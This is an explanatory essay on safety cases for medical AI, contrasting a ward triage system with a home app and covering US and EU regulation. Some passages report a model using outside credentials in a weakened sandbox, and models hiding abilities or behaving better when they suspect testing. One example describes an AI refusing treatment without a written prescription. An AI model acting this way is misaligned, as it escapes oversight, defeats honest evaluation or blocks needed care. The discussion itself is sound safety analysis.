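A serious incident should trigger a review even if every context statement still seems true, because it may reveal a hazard that nobody listed. A long period without reports from home users should also trigger one, because the users may simply not know where to send them.

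Hinata's simple retraining rule takes a lot of work to apply. To find out whether accuracy in use has dropped by more than 3%, someone has to listen to what patients said and compare it with how the software interpreted it. If accuracy is about 90%, they need nearly 400 randomly chosen answers to estimate it to within three percentage points. The calls that reviewers already check aren't enough on their own, because many were sent for review when Hinata's confidence was low. An overall figure could also hide a serious decline in how well Hinata recognises one rare symptom.

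Retraining also changes the product, so test results for one version don't automatically apply to the next. A model retrained every quarter goes through at least four versions a year. Aftab organises the safety case in modules so that developers can replace the part about the language model without rewriting the rest. They should still test some whole calls each time the model changes, because a new model may make different mistakes and send different cases to the human reviewers.

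Another option is to lock the model in use, train a separate copy, and release the copy only after thorough testing. Sujan and colleagues point out that this may be too slow when a model has a known fault or must adapt quickly to something new. For the triage system, the developer could keep the locked model while testing the update, but add a temporary control, such as rating every case of a newly recognised illness as urgent.

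The hospital knows about changes in its nursing staff and the developer knows about changes to the software, so neither has all the information. One developer in the infusion study wanted to be told when a system went wrong, but said that contracts would have to specify who collects the data and who pays for it. The hospital and the developer could agree before installation what each must report, how quickly, and which of them can switch the system off.

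When an app is sold directly to patients, the developer has to do all of this alone, and may have little money for it if sales are poor. If the company closes, the app could stay on people's phones for years with nobody checking whether its safety case is still true. The developer could guard against this by building in an expiry date. If nobody has reviewed and renewed the safety case by then, the app would stop rating symptoms and tell people how to reach a nurse.

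## What does the law require for professional use and for use by patients?

The United States and Europe have rules that depend on who will use a medical AI. Most of these rules are based on the use its maker intends, which has much the same role in law as the stated context has in a safety argument. In the United States, software can count as a medical device when its maker sells it to patients but not when the maker sells it to doctors.

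### The American test: can a professional check the advice?

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device under American law, and the FDA regulates it. In December 2016, Congress made an exception for some software that supports clinical decisions. The exception is now part of the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

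- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from sensors.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

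Software for patients can't qualify for the exception, because the last two conditions mention only health professionals. The FDA's guidance on the exception, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), confirms that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. A "professional" here is someone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, which includes a ward nurse but not a well-read parent. Congress was relying on a trained person to spot bad advice, as the hospital's safety argument does.

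The FDA published the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version that critics had accused of adding conditions that were not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA still thinks software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options falls outside the exception, but it now won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change doesn't help patient software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency didn't ask for public comment before issuing the new guidance, which is unusual for a revision of this size.

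One of the FDA's examples shows how the rules differ for professionals and patients. A program for professionals analyses the medical information of someone with seasonal allergies, identifies the class of over-the-counter drug likely to help most, and lists the medicines in that class. This program is not a device if the professional can review the basis of its advice. The FDA recommends that the developer state who the software is for, what information it needs, how it was built and tested, and what patients the data came from. It also recommends that the program point out gaps in the information about the patient. A developer who followed these recommendations would have documented much of the context that a safety argument needs.

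Now suppose the developer offers the same program as an app to people with allergies, who can buy the same medicines without a prescription. The app is a device because the exception covers only software for professionals. This is true however well the app's output is explained, even though a clear explanation might help a patient as much as a pharmacist.

The FDA doesn't review every device before sale. Under its existing policies, which also cover patient software, it doesn't enforce the device rules for some low-risk functions. In the 2022 version of its policy on mobile medical apps, these included symptom questionnaires that recommend a type of healthcare facility. The allergy app might therefore reach patients without review, just like the professional version. The patient version's legal position would be weaker, though, because the FDA could start enforcing the rules without a new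 law.

Neither version of the invented triage system would qualify for the exception. The FDA's list of devices includes software that alerts a professional to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, and software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The agency won't enforce the rules against a professional tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from factors such as smoking and blood pressure, but it will if the tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

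So having trained users matters a great deal for the allergy program but, on this point, not at all for the triage system. That seems right, because clinicians in the trials often missed an AI's errors even when they had plenty of time.

### Europe: the same device with extra duties

EU law has no similar exception for professional users. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, software with a medical purpose is a device whoever uses it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if the result could be death or irreversible harm. The ward system and the home app could both be in class IIb or III.

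The user affects what the maker has to design and show. The regulation defines a lay person as someone without formal education in a relevant field of healthcare or medicine, and it adds several duties for devices that lay people will use:

- The device has to work properly given the skills and means that lay people have, and given the variation in technique and surroundings that the maker can reasonably anticipate.
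- The maker has to reduce the risk of mistakes in handling the device, and in interpreting its results, as far as possible.
- Where appropriate, users must be able to check that the device is working, and must get a warning if it fails to produce a valid result.
- The instructions must be easy to understand and apply, and must explain when to consult a professional.

These duties closely fit the invented app. After the study by Nessler and colleagues, a maker could hardly call a misplaced cuff unforeseeable. The maker must also design against users misinterpreting "not urgent" as a diagnosis. If the readings are impossible, the app should refuse to give a rating and tell the user why.

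But "as far as possible" and "where appropriate" leave a lot to judgement. The regulation sets no limit on the share of lay users who may misread a result, whereas the FDA's guidance on glucose meters gives numerical limits for accuracy. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether an app's maker has done enough.

The EU's AI Act goes further in making context part of the law. It defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use intended by its provider, usually the developer, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents count as evidence of that purpose. "Trained nurses on a staffed ward" would be part of the triage system's legal definition, whereas a safety argument might put it in a box at the edge of a diagram. For high-risk systems, the provider must also deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse and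 consider how much training and experience it can expect of whoever deploys the system.

A hospital that uses a high-risk system will have its own duties as a "deployer". It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so a patient at home isn't a deployer. When a developer sells an app directly to patients, nobody in the home therefore has a legal duty to oversee it. The NHS standards leave a similar gap because they are written for products that an organisation deploys.

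### What happens when someone changes the purpose?

Suppose a hospital starts giving the ward system's software to patients when they go home. Under the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The hospital would then have to show that the system is safe for lay users at home, because the developer's evidence and instructions cover only nurses on a ward.

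The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. If a change of purpose goes beyond what the original assessment covered, it counts as a substantial modification, and whoever makes it becomes the provider and needs a new assessment. The rule can also apply to a system that wasn't originally high-risk. For example, a company that turned an appointment-booking assistant into a triage tool could become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would then have to give the new one information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

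This puts the duty on the hospital, which knows the new setting and chose to use the software there. But the hospital may know little about how the model works and would probably need the developer's help with the technical evidence. It may be simpler to ask the developer to extend the intended purpose before any patient takes the software home.

Neither rule covers a change that no organisation has made. If patients start using the ward system at home on their own initiative, its official purpose stays the same even though its use has changed.

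### When do the AI Act's rules start?

The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
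|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The triage system may belong in both rows, because Annex III also lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems. Its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date unless a regulator confirms that the later one applies.

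The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the rules will start even if the other standards are late.

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A home app released in July 2028 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, though the Medical Device Regulation would still apply. Because the test refers to changes in design, it is less clear whether the rules would apply if the developer offered the same design to a new group of users.

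According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), medical devices are still among the products to which the AI Act's full high-risk rules apply directly. This could change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed amending both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act's list of product laws.

### Illinois and Utah

American states license health professionals, and some have used that power to decide what AI may do without a licensed professional. In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which covers AI in therapy. A licensed therapist can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and preparing notes, but remains fully responsible for the results. If the therapist wants to record or transcribe sessions for an AI, the client has to agree in writing. The therapist can't let the AI make independent therapeutic decisions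 or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and has to review and approve any treatment plan it drafts.

Illinois also forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional provides it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Even if a large trial showed that an AI therapist helped people at home, its developer couldn't offer it in Illinois until legislators changed the law.

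The law protects people from untested products but offers no alternative to those who have no therapist. It also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so someone who tells a general chatbot about their depression every night may not be protected, even though the conversation could look a lot like therapy.

Utah allows AI to do more without a professional, but only in narrow areas and under supervision that loosens over time. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each prescription after the AI issues it. After that, a physician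 checks only a weekly sample.

The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Renewing a prescription is usually easier than writing a new one, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Prescribing for acne is a cautious next step, since choosing the wrong cream is much less likely to kill a patient than missing a case of sepsis.

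Utah can relax its own rules about who may prescribe, but it can't change the federal definition of a medical device. A company in a state pilot still has to work out whether its product meets that definition and, if so, what the FDA requires.

### What can the first 500 patients show?

Staging limits the damage from a serious fault. If the AI chose an unsuitable treatment for one patient in 20, the physician would see about five such cases among the first 100 patients and could step in before any of them used the treatment. Staging also lets the company find practical problems, such as a question that patients keep misunderstanding, while few people are using the service.

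It is much less useful for finding rare errors. The table shows the probability of finding at least one dangerous prescription, if errors occur independently.

| True rate of dangerous prescriptions | Chance of at least one in the first 100 patients | In the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Even if reviewers recognised every dangerous prescription and found none among all 500 patients, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or six patients in every 1,000. If they missed two-thirds of dangerous prescriptions, as the doctors did in the study by Biro and colleagues, the rate could be 1.8%.

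Reviewers also can't see what the patient didn't mention. For instance, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If a patient doesn't report that she is pregnant, a physician who reads the same answers as the AI will probably approve the same cream. Phoning each patient a few weeks later could uncover such mistakes and would show whether the treatment worked.

The supervision is part of the setting, and it changes from one stage to the next. Results from the first 100 patients are evidence about the AI together with a physician who can stop a prescription. Once the physician checks only a weekly sample, the AI acts alone for most patients, so the company needs a different safety argument. The early results can contribute to that argument if someone records what the AI would have prescribed if the physician hadn't stepped in. They would be stronger evidence if the physician chose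 a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, so that automation bias couldn't lead the physician to agree with the AI.

The weekly sample is the weakest stage for catching individual errors. In an invented example, the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of them dangerous, and a physician checks 20 at random. Each week's sample has a 2% chance of including the dangerous one, so finding the first would take almost a year on average. Checking the riskiest cases as well, such as patients who take several medicines, would work better than a random sample alone.

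The same staging would be far too weak for the invented triage app. If 1% of home users are seriously ill, the first 500 users would include about five seriously ill people. Even if the app rated all five correctly, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 55%. A review after the event would also come too late for somebody who had already stayed at home with sepsis. The app's stages should depend on how many seriously ill people it has rated correctly, not on how many people have used it.

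The FDA is considering a related trade-off for the whole country. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with no regulatory force, and took comments until 19 October. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) highlights the agency's question about whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly favours the idea. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model in one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

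That argument works better for hospital use than for home use, where a maker can easily lose track of people. Before accepting less pre-release evidence, the FDA should ask the maker to show that it can trace what happens to its users. The agency already has a pilot, TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from authorisation before sale, according to MedTech Dive. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, which Illinois law appears to forbid.

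### Do legal labels describe the real users?

Rules based on a product's intended users have a weakness, because other people may use it too. A developer could label a symptom checker "for health professionals only" but put it in an ordinary app store, where thousands of patients could download it. If the label alone determined which rules applied, the developer could use it to avoid the rules for patient software.

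In the United States, a product's label doesn't settle its intended use, because the FDA can also infer that use from the product's design, its advertising and how the company distributes it. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns companies that a product's claims or functions can bring it under FDA oversight. A company would therefore struggle to present an app as a tool for doctors if the app asked users about "your symptoms" and never checked for a professional licence.

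The August discussion paper takes the same approach to disclaimers. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's view that an instruction may still be an instruction even with "talk to your doctor" added. The agency is also looking at how a conversation can move from general information to advice about what to do. It is considering whether software for patients carries more risk because, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

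The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains that the health secretary can apply device rules to a software function that had qualified for the professional exception if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This requires notice, a period for comment and a final order, so it would be a slow way to deal with an app that had quickly become popular with patients.

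European regulators instead require makers to consider foreseeable misuse. If a maker can reasonably expect patients to get hold of a professional tool, it must assess the risk and address it. This works well for products that are already medical devices, but it doesn't help when the maker denies any medical purpose, because then the device rules don't apply. The EU's highest court considered this problem in a 2012 case between the companies Brain Products and BioSemi. BioSemi sold equipment that recorded electrical activity in the human body, including the brain, and stated that it wasn't for medical use. The court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose.

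The objection is therefore strongest against general chatbots, which many people already ask about their health. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the FDA paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. Mondaq, reporting on the FDA's work on AI for mental health, notes that consumers may be unable to tell a medical device from a wellness app that the agency doesn't oversee.

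Regulators would still find it hard to give up intended use. They need a rule they can apply before a product is on sale, when it has no users. A maker also can't reasonably be held responsible for every strange thing a customer does. But once the product is in use, the maker can find out who the users are, and the law could rely more on that information. A professional tool could require a licence number at sign-up, and its maker could survey a sample of users every few months. If a large share were patients, the maker would have to lock them out or produce the evidence required for lay use, whatever the label said.

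## Can a general-purpose model be shown safe before its setting is known?

Rules based on intended use are hardest to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer builds it without a single use in mind. The invented ward system and phone app could both run on the same language model, and the company that trained it might know nothing about either product. The company still has to decide whether to release the model, so it needs a safety argument before anyone has decided to use the model in a ward or a home.

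Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid and colleagues call this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety is work on the model itself, whatever its later use, such as testing whether it could evade human control or would explain how to make a bomb. A patient using a health app needs both kinds, because testing the model for bomb-making instructions doesn't show whether patients will misread the words "not urgent".

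### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that, with few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningless without a specified context. One example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the main defences outside the model, such as in email scanners.

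A health chatbot can also lack the fact that makes its answer dangerous, as when it tells someone to drink plenty of water without knowing they have heart failure. But the essay is a poor argument against testing health models, because it is mainly about misuse, and a patient who asks about chest pain isn't misusing the chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor leave over-reliance on medical advice outside their scope, and say that studying models makes sense for that problem. Unlike a phisher, who hides the context on purpose, most patients are willing to share it, so a model can recover some of the missing information by asking good questions.

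In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. This distinction fits health products well. If a model invents drug doses, every product that uses it has the same fault, and its developer can fix the fault once instead of leaving each app maker to write its own filter. But training the model can't provide other safeguards, such as a nurse in the patient's home.

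Some of the disagreement is about the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the safety engineers' meaning, which covers harm to health, property or the environment. They find that people working on AI have stretched the word to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They don't say whether this is progress. A hospital manager and a model developer could both call a model safe and mean different things.

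The definition of a safety case requires an operating environment. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that this environment can be broad, so a developer can make a case even for a model that anyone can use for anything. The environment includes who can access the model and how, so it could be "anyone with a free online account". The developer can then argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if somebody tried to make it do so. In their illustration, the risk is unacceptable if the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million.

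An argument from inability works for some dangers. If a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the developer can rule out that danger without knowing who will use the model. The same argument does almost nothing to show that a health app is safe. At the rates in the earlier invented example, an app with ten million users would miss emergencies that left 4,000 people with lasting harm, but they would be harmed one at a time, in separate homes, so no single event would come near the threshold.

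Buhl and colleagues deliberately focus on catastrophes, and they ask developers to list uses that the safety case doesn't cover, giving medical diagnosis as an example. They add in a footnote that the developer may have to explain how it will prevent uses outside the scope. This is hard for a general chatbot, because people ask it about their symptoms whether or not the safety case covers diagnosis. Buhl and colleagues also concede that nobody can assess every risk scenario individually for such a widely used system, and that developers may have to write cases for specific applications instead.

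### How the BIG argument joins the two

Habli and colleagues try to connect both kinds of work in their Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument. The table paraphrases the main claim of each of its four kinds of argument, and the last column applies these claims to the invented home app.

| Argument | Main claim | For the home app |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Everyone affected gets a fair share of the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on their freedom to decide | People who live alone don't bear most of the risk while people with a carer get most of the benefit |
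| System safety | The system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life | The app, its users and the telephone nurse together catch enough emergencies |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets the safety requirements that engineers set for it, in the defined environment | The model, once adapted for triage, rates enough seriously ill people urgent from readings they took themselves |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | The underlying model doesn't hide what it can do during tests |

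The ethics argument is at the top because safety can conflict with other things people value, such as privacy, and somebody has to justify the trade-off. It includes the claims that no group bears risk without any benefit and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. An app that works badly on old phones could easily make the second claim false.

One or more system arguments support the ethics argument, and each has to show that the system is sufficiently safe both inside and outside its defined operating context. The app's context covers an adult who types in readings from a working cuff. If a mother types in her baby's pulse instead, the app doesn't have to triage the baby, but it has to detect the problem, withhold a rating and show her whom to ring. The claim about operation outside the context matters much more at home than on a ward, because a ward can keep many unusual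 users away from its system and an app can't.

People in hospitals also depart from the written context, often for good reasons. In one of the York examples, the standard procedure is that intensive care nurses should have a written prescription before starting an infusion. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to start before the prescription is written. An AI that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but delay the treatment.

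Engineers then use the hazards to set safety requirements, and use those requirements to design the model. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The first version of the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The developers then added the change in dose to the model's inputs and penalised large jumps during training, and the figure fell to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and it doesn't show that patients would do better. But the developers would have had no reason to penalise large jumps if they hadn't known about the hazard on the ward.

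A system may use a model trained for one purpose, a general-purpose model, or a purpose-specific model built on a general-purpose one. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues that each capability either is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome or has controls that reduce the risk. The developer also has to define which outcomes are unacceptable.

Habli and colleagues summarise their position as "Context is Key, but Capability Assurance is Essential." Some behaviour is worrying in any setting, such as hiding an ability during tests or undermining human oversight. They prefer not to label such behaviour safe or unsafe, but they want developers to ensure, with high confidence, that models don't show it, and to assess the safety risk as soon as the deployment setting is decided.

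They compare these capabilities to common causes of failure, such as a flood. The comparison suits health products because if a model behaves more carefully whenever it detects a test, the hospital's and the home app's results will both look better than they should, and neither product's maker is likely to find out. Only someone who studies the model closely could discover the problem, so even someone who cares only about patients has a strong reason to do upstream work.

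The BIG argument is weakest where it links the general-purpose model to the product. The pattern allows such a link but doesn't settle which results from the model's evaluation a product's maker may rely on. Its example of such evidence is a British and American government evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. An app maker would learn nothing from it about missed emergencies. Habli and colleagues themselves call for more case studies of real systems.

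Safety engineers object to how AI developers argue for safety as well as to what they test. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that safety cases for frontier models concentrate on the decision to release, and treat a model as safe because the developer couldn't find anything wrong with it by then. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, with test flights as only one step. In their worked example, each hazard has controls during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons knowledge, the developer might change the training data, train the model to refuse, and add a safeguard for requests that still get through.

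Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case that grows during development and continues after release, so the gap between the two camps is smaller than the criticism suggests. But the top claim in the worked example, that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, specifies no users or place, and a better process doesn't supply them. *What's Your Context* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers engineers who have to build somebody else's closed model into products such as clinical conversational assistants. The researchers find that the development of these models can be too complex for established, context-specific methods.

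### A part designed before the car

Suppliers of car parts have a similar problem, because they may design a part before they know which car will contain it. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car and shows that the part is safe if those assumptions hold. The integrator, usually the carmaker, then checks each assumption against the car's actual design. If one is false, somebody has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

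McDermid and colleagues use an electric motor as an example of a component analysed out of context. A supplier might sell the same motor for raising a car window or for helping the driver steer. If the motor starts by itself, the window may trap a child's fingers, while the steering may send the car into oncoming traffic. The safe response to a fault also differs, because a window motor can just stop, but a steering motor that stops in the middle of a bend may leave the driver struggling with a suddenly heavy wheel. The supplier can measure the motor's torque, temperature limits and failure rate in advance, but can't say how dangerous a failure would be or whether the motor should stop when a fault is suspected.

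A language model has the same difficulty with refusals. If it declines to answer a nurse, the nurse carries on as before. If it declines to answer someone alone at home at night, that person may do nothing. A motor at least has few inputs, whereas people can type anything into a language model, so a list of assumptions about its use will never be complete. Even a partial list would give a product's maker something definite to check. For a model in a triage product, it might look like this:

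| The model's developer assumes that | Maker of the ward system | Maker of the home app |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets the person's age, medicines and main conditions | Takes them from the patient's record and audits a sample | Asks the user, and tests how often the answers are right |
| Other software removes impossible readings first | Tests the filter with hospital equipment | Tests it with readings from users' own cuffs |
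| Someone able to spot a wrong answer reads it before anybody acts | Rehearses with planted errors | Finds this false; adds a telephone nurse or asks the developer for a model tested without one |
| The person has another source of help if the model refuses or the service fails | Rehearses the return to paper charts | Shows a telephone number that works offline, and tests whether people ring it |
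| Each conversation is about one patient | Starts a new conversation for each bed | Tests what happens when a parent asks about two children |
| Messages resemble those in the developer's tests | Compares them with a sample of nurses' notes | Repeats the tests with users' spelling, slang and languages |
| The product's own instructions don't weaken the model's advice to seek emergency care | Tests the model with the final instructions | Does the same after every change of wording |
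| The model stays the same until the maker has retested it | Gets this in the contract | Gets this in the contract, and plans for the day the version retires |

The last assumption is often false. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without warning. An app maker might miss such a change unless it reran a fixed set of test cases every day.

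Some of a developer's evidence can be used in the safety argument for a particular setting if it shows how the model performs under conditions that vary between settings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer shows its model recommends urgent care in 99% of emergencies when the description is complete, and in 40% when something important is missing. Ward nurses give complete descriptions 98% of the time, and home users 70%. The ward product would then recommend urgent care in 98% of emergencies (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.40), and the home app in 81% (0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.40).

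The developer could establish the first two figures before it had any customers, but only the product makers can supply the other two. The calculation also shows that the app maker would do better to spend its money on follow-up questions than on making the model more reliable with complete descriptions. A model that never failed on complete descriptions would raise the home figure from 81% to 82%, while follow-up questions that increased the share of complete descriptions to 90% would raise it to 93%.

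The method depends on the maker doing its half of the work. Emergo by UL similarly advises device makers who use general-purpose models to evaluate the risks of the specific intended use and to involve clinicians and patient representatives. A carmaker that skipped its half would sell cars with an unchecked steering motor. A small app company can start selling a week after it gets access to a model, and the model's developer may never ask for the completed list.

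### One model, two releases

Developers already adapt the same model to different users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces two products that share an underlying model, both released on 9 November. Fable is open to everybody and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

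Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block high-risk security tasks and most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers instead. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the shared underlying model before release. Those tests support the safety arguments for both Fable and Mythos, but the argument for Fable also relies on filters that work for any user, while the one for Mythos relies on checks of who the user is. The home app and the ward system differ in much the same way, because the app has to rely on its design while the ward can rely on its staff.

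The split also shows how arguments from inability can fail as models improve. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which introduced the first such pair in June, says that without safeguards the model's abilities could cause serious damage. Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to do harm, its case rests on safeguards and access, and it has to say who the users are, which makes upstream arguments more like downstream ones. The context can also change quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from limiting this class of model to a handful of organisations to releasing a public version in less than three months.

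Anthropic described Fable 5 as "safe for general use". The safeguards behind that phrase cover subjects such as hacking and dangerous biology. A hospital buyer who took the phrase as a claim about patients would be reading too much into it, as one would expect from Fearnley and Habli's account of the word "safety".

The filters could complicate a health product's safety argument. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5.2 blocks far less, with about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. But suppose a triage app ran on Fable and the filter sent 1% of its conversations, perhaps some about unusual infections, to the older model. A study of 120,000 home users would include about 1,200 seriously ill people, and the older model would have answered only about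 12 of them. Even if it rated all 12 correctly, its true sensitivity could be as low as 78%. The app maker would need to know that the older model was handling some conversations and test it separately.

Upstream tests also take place in a particular setting, the laboratory. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. But both new models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it also draws on other evidence, including reviews of internal transcripts and studies of the model's inner workings.

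For health, a developer has to divide users by what they know and who is with them, because dividing them by trust doesn't address the risk to patients at home. Anthropic's verification programmes are meant to keep out people who might do harm on purpose. A patient who misreads a rating has no bad intentions and would pass any such check.

Some developers offer separate health products for consumers and clinicians. The clinicians' version could list possible diagnoses with doses, while the consumers' version could ask more questions and end with one clear next step. If both versions use the same model, tests of its medical knowledge could support the safety arguments for both. Buyers shouldn't assume the models are the same, since ChatGPT Health ran on a small model when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it. Trials with users can't support both arguments, because users have to do different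 things with each version.

Usage policies, the terms that developers set for businesses using their models, are another way to separate the groups. Some set stricter rules for advice that consumers will see, such as requiring a qualified professional to review it first. Such a rule resembles the third assumption in the table and would require the invented app to have its telephone nurse. The safety argument would still need evidence that the nurse exists and has time to read the advice. Anthropic makes organisations apply before they can use Mythos. A developer could likewise ask the makers of health products for their completed list of assumptions before giving them access, though this would not help people who take their symptoms straight to a general chatbot.

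### A nurse with a consumer chatbot

Hospital staff cross the boundary between professional and consumer products in the other direction when they use consumer chatbots. A nurse on the invented ward might doubt a "not urgent" rating, take out her own phone and describe the patient to a chatbot. She has training that the home argument can't assume, so she may well use the answer better than a patient would. But the hospital's argument doesn't cover the chatbot, and the chatbot's developer may have designed it for people asking about themselves.

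Some of the problems are mundane. The chatbot may advise going to the emergency department when the patient is already in hospital. It doesn't have the patient's record, only what the nurse has time to type. If she includes details that identify the patient, those details leave the hospital's control. After an incident, the hospital may have no record of what the chatbot wrote or which version wrote it.

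The most serious problem is that the chatbot may look like an independent second opinion. Suppose it misses 10% of emergencies, as the ward's system does. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of emergencies would get past both. But if both products run on the same model and make mistakes on the same patients, nearly 10% could get past both, and the nurse would drop a correct doubt because the two products agreed. She can't tell which situation she is in, because neither product is likely to display the name of its underlying model.

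An anonymous survey of how staff use chatbots would be a better start than a ban. A ban would be hard to enforce on a night shift and could make staff hide what they do, so the hospital would know even less about its own setting. If many nurses use chatbots to check drug doses, the hospital could provide an approved tool for that task, with a log and a fixed version, and add it to the safety case. It could also ask the supplier of its triage system which model the system uses, and choose a second tool that runs on a different model. Different models can still make the same mistakes, so the hospital would have to run both tools on the same past cases and count the emergencies that both miss.
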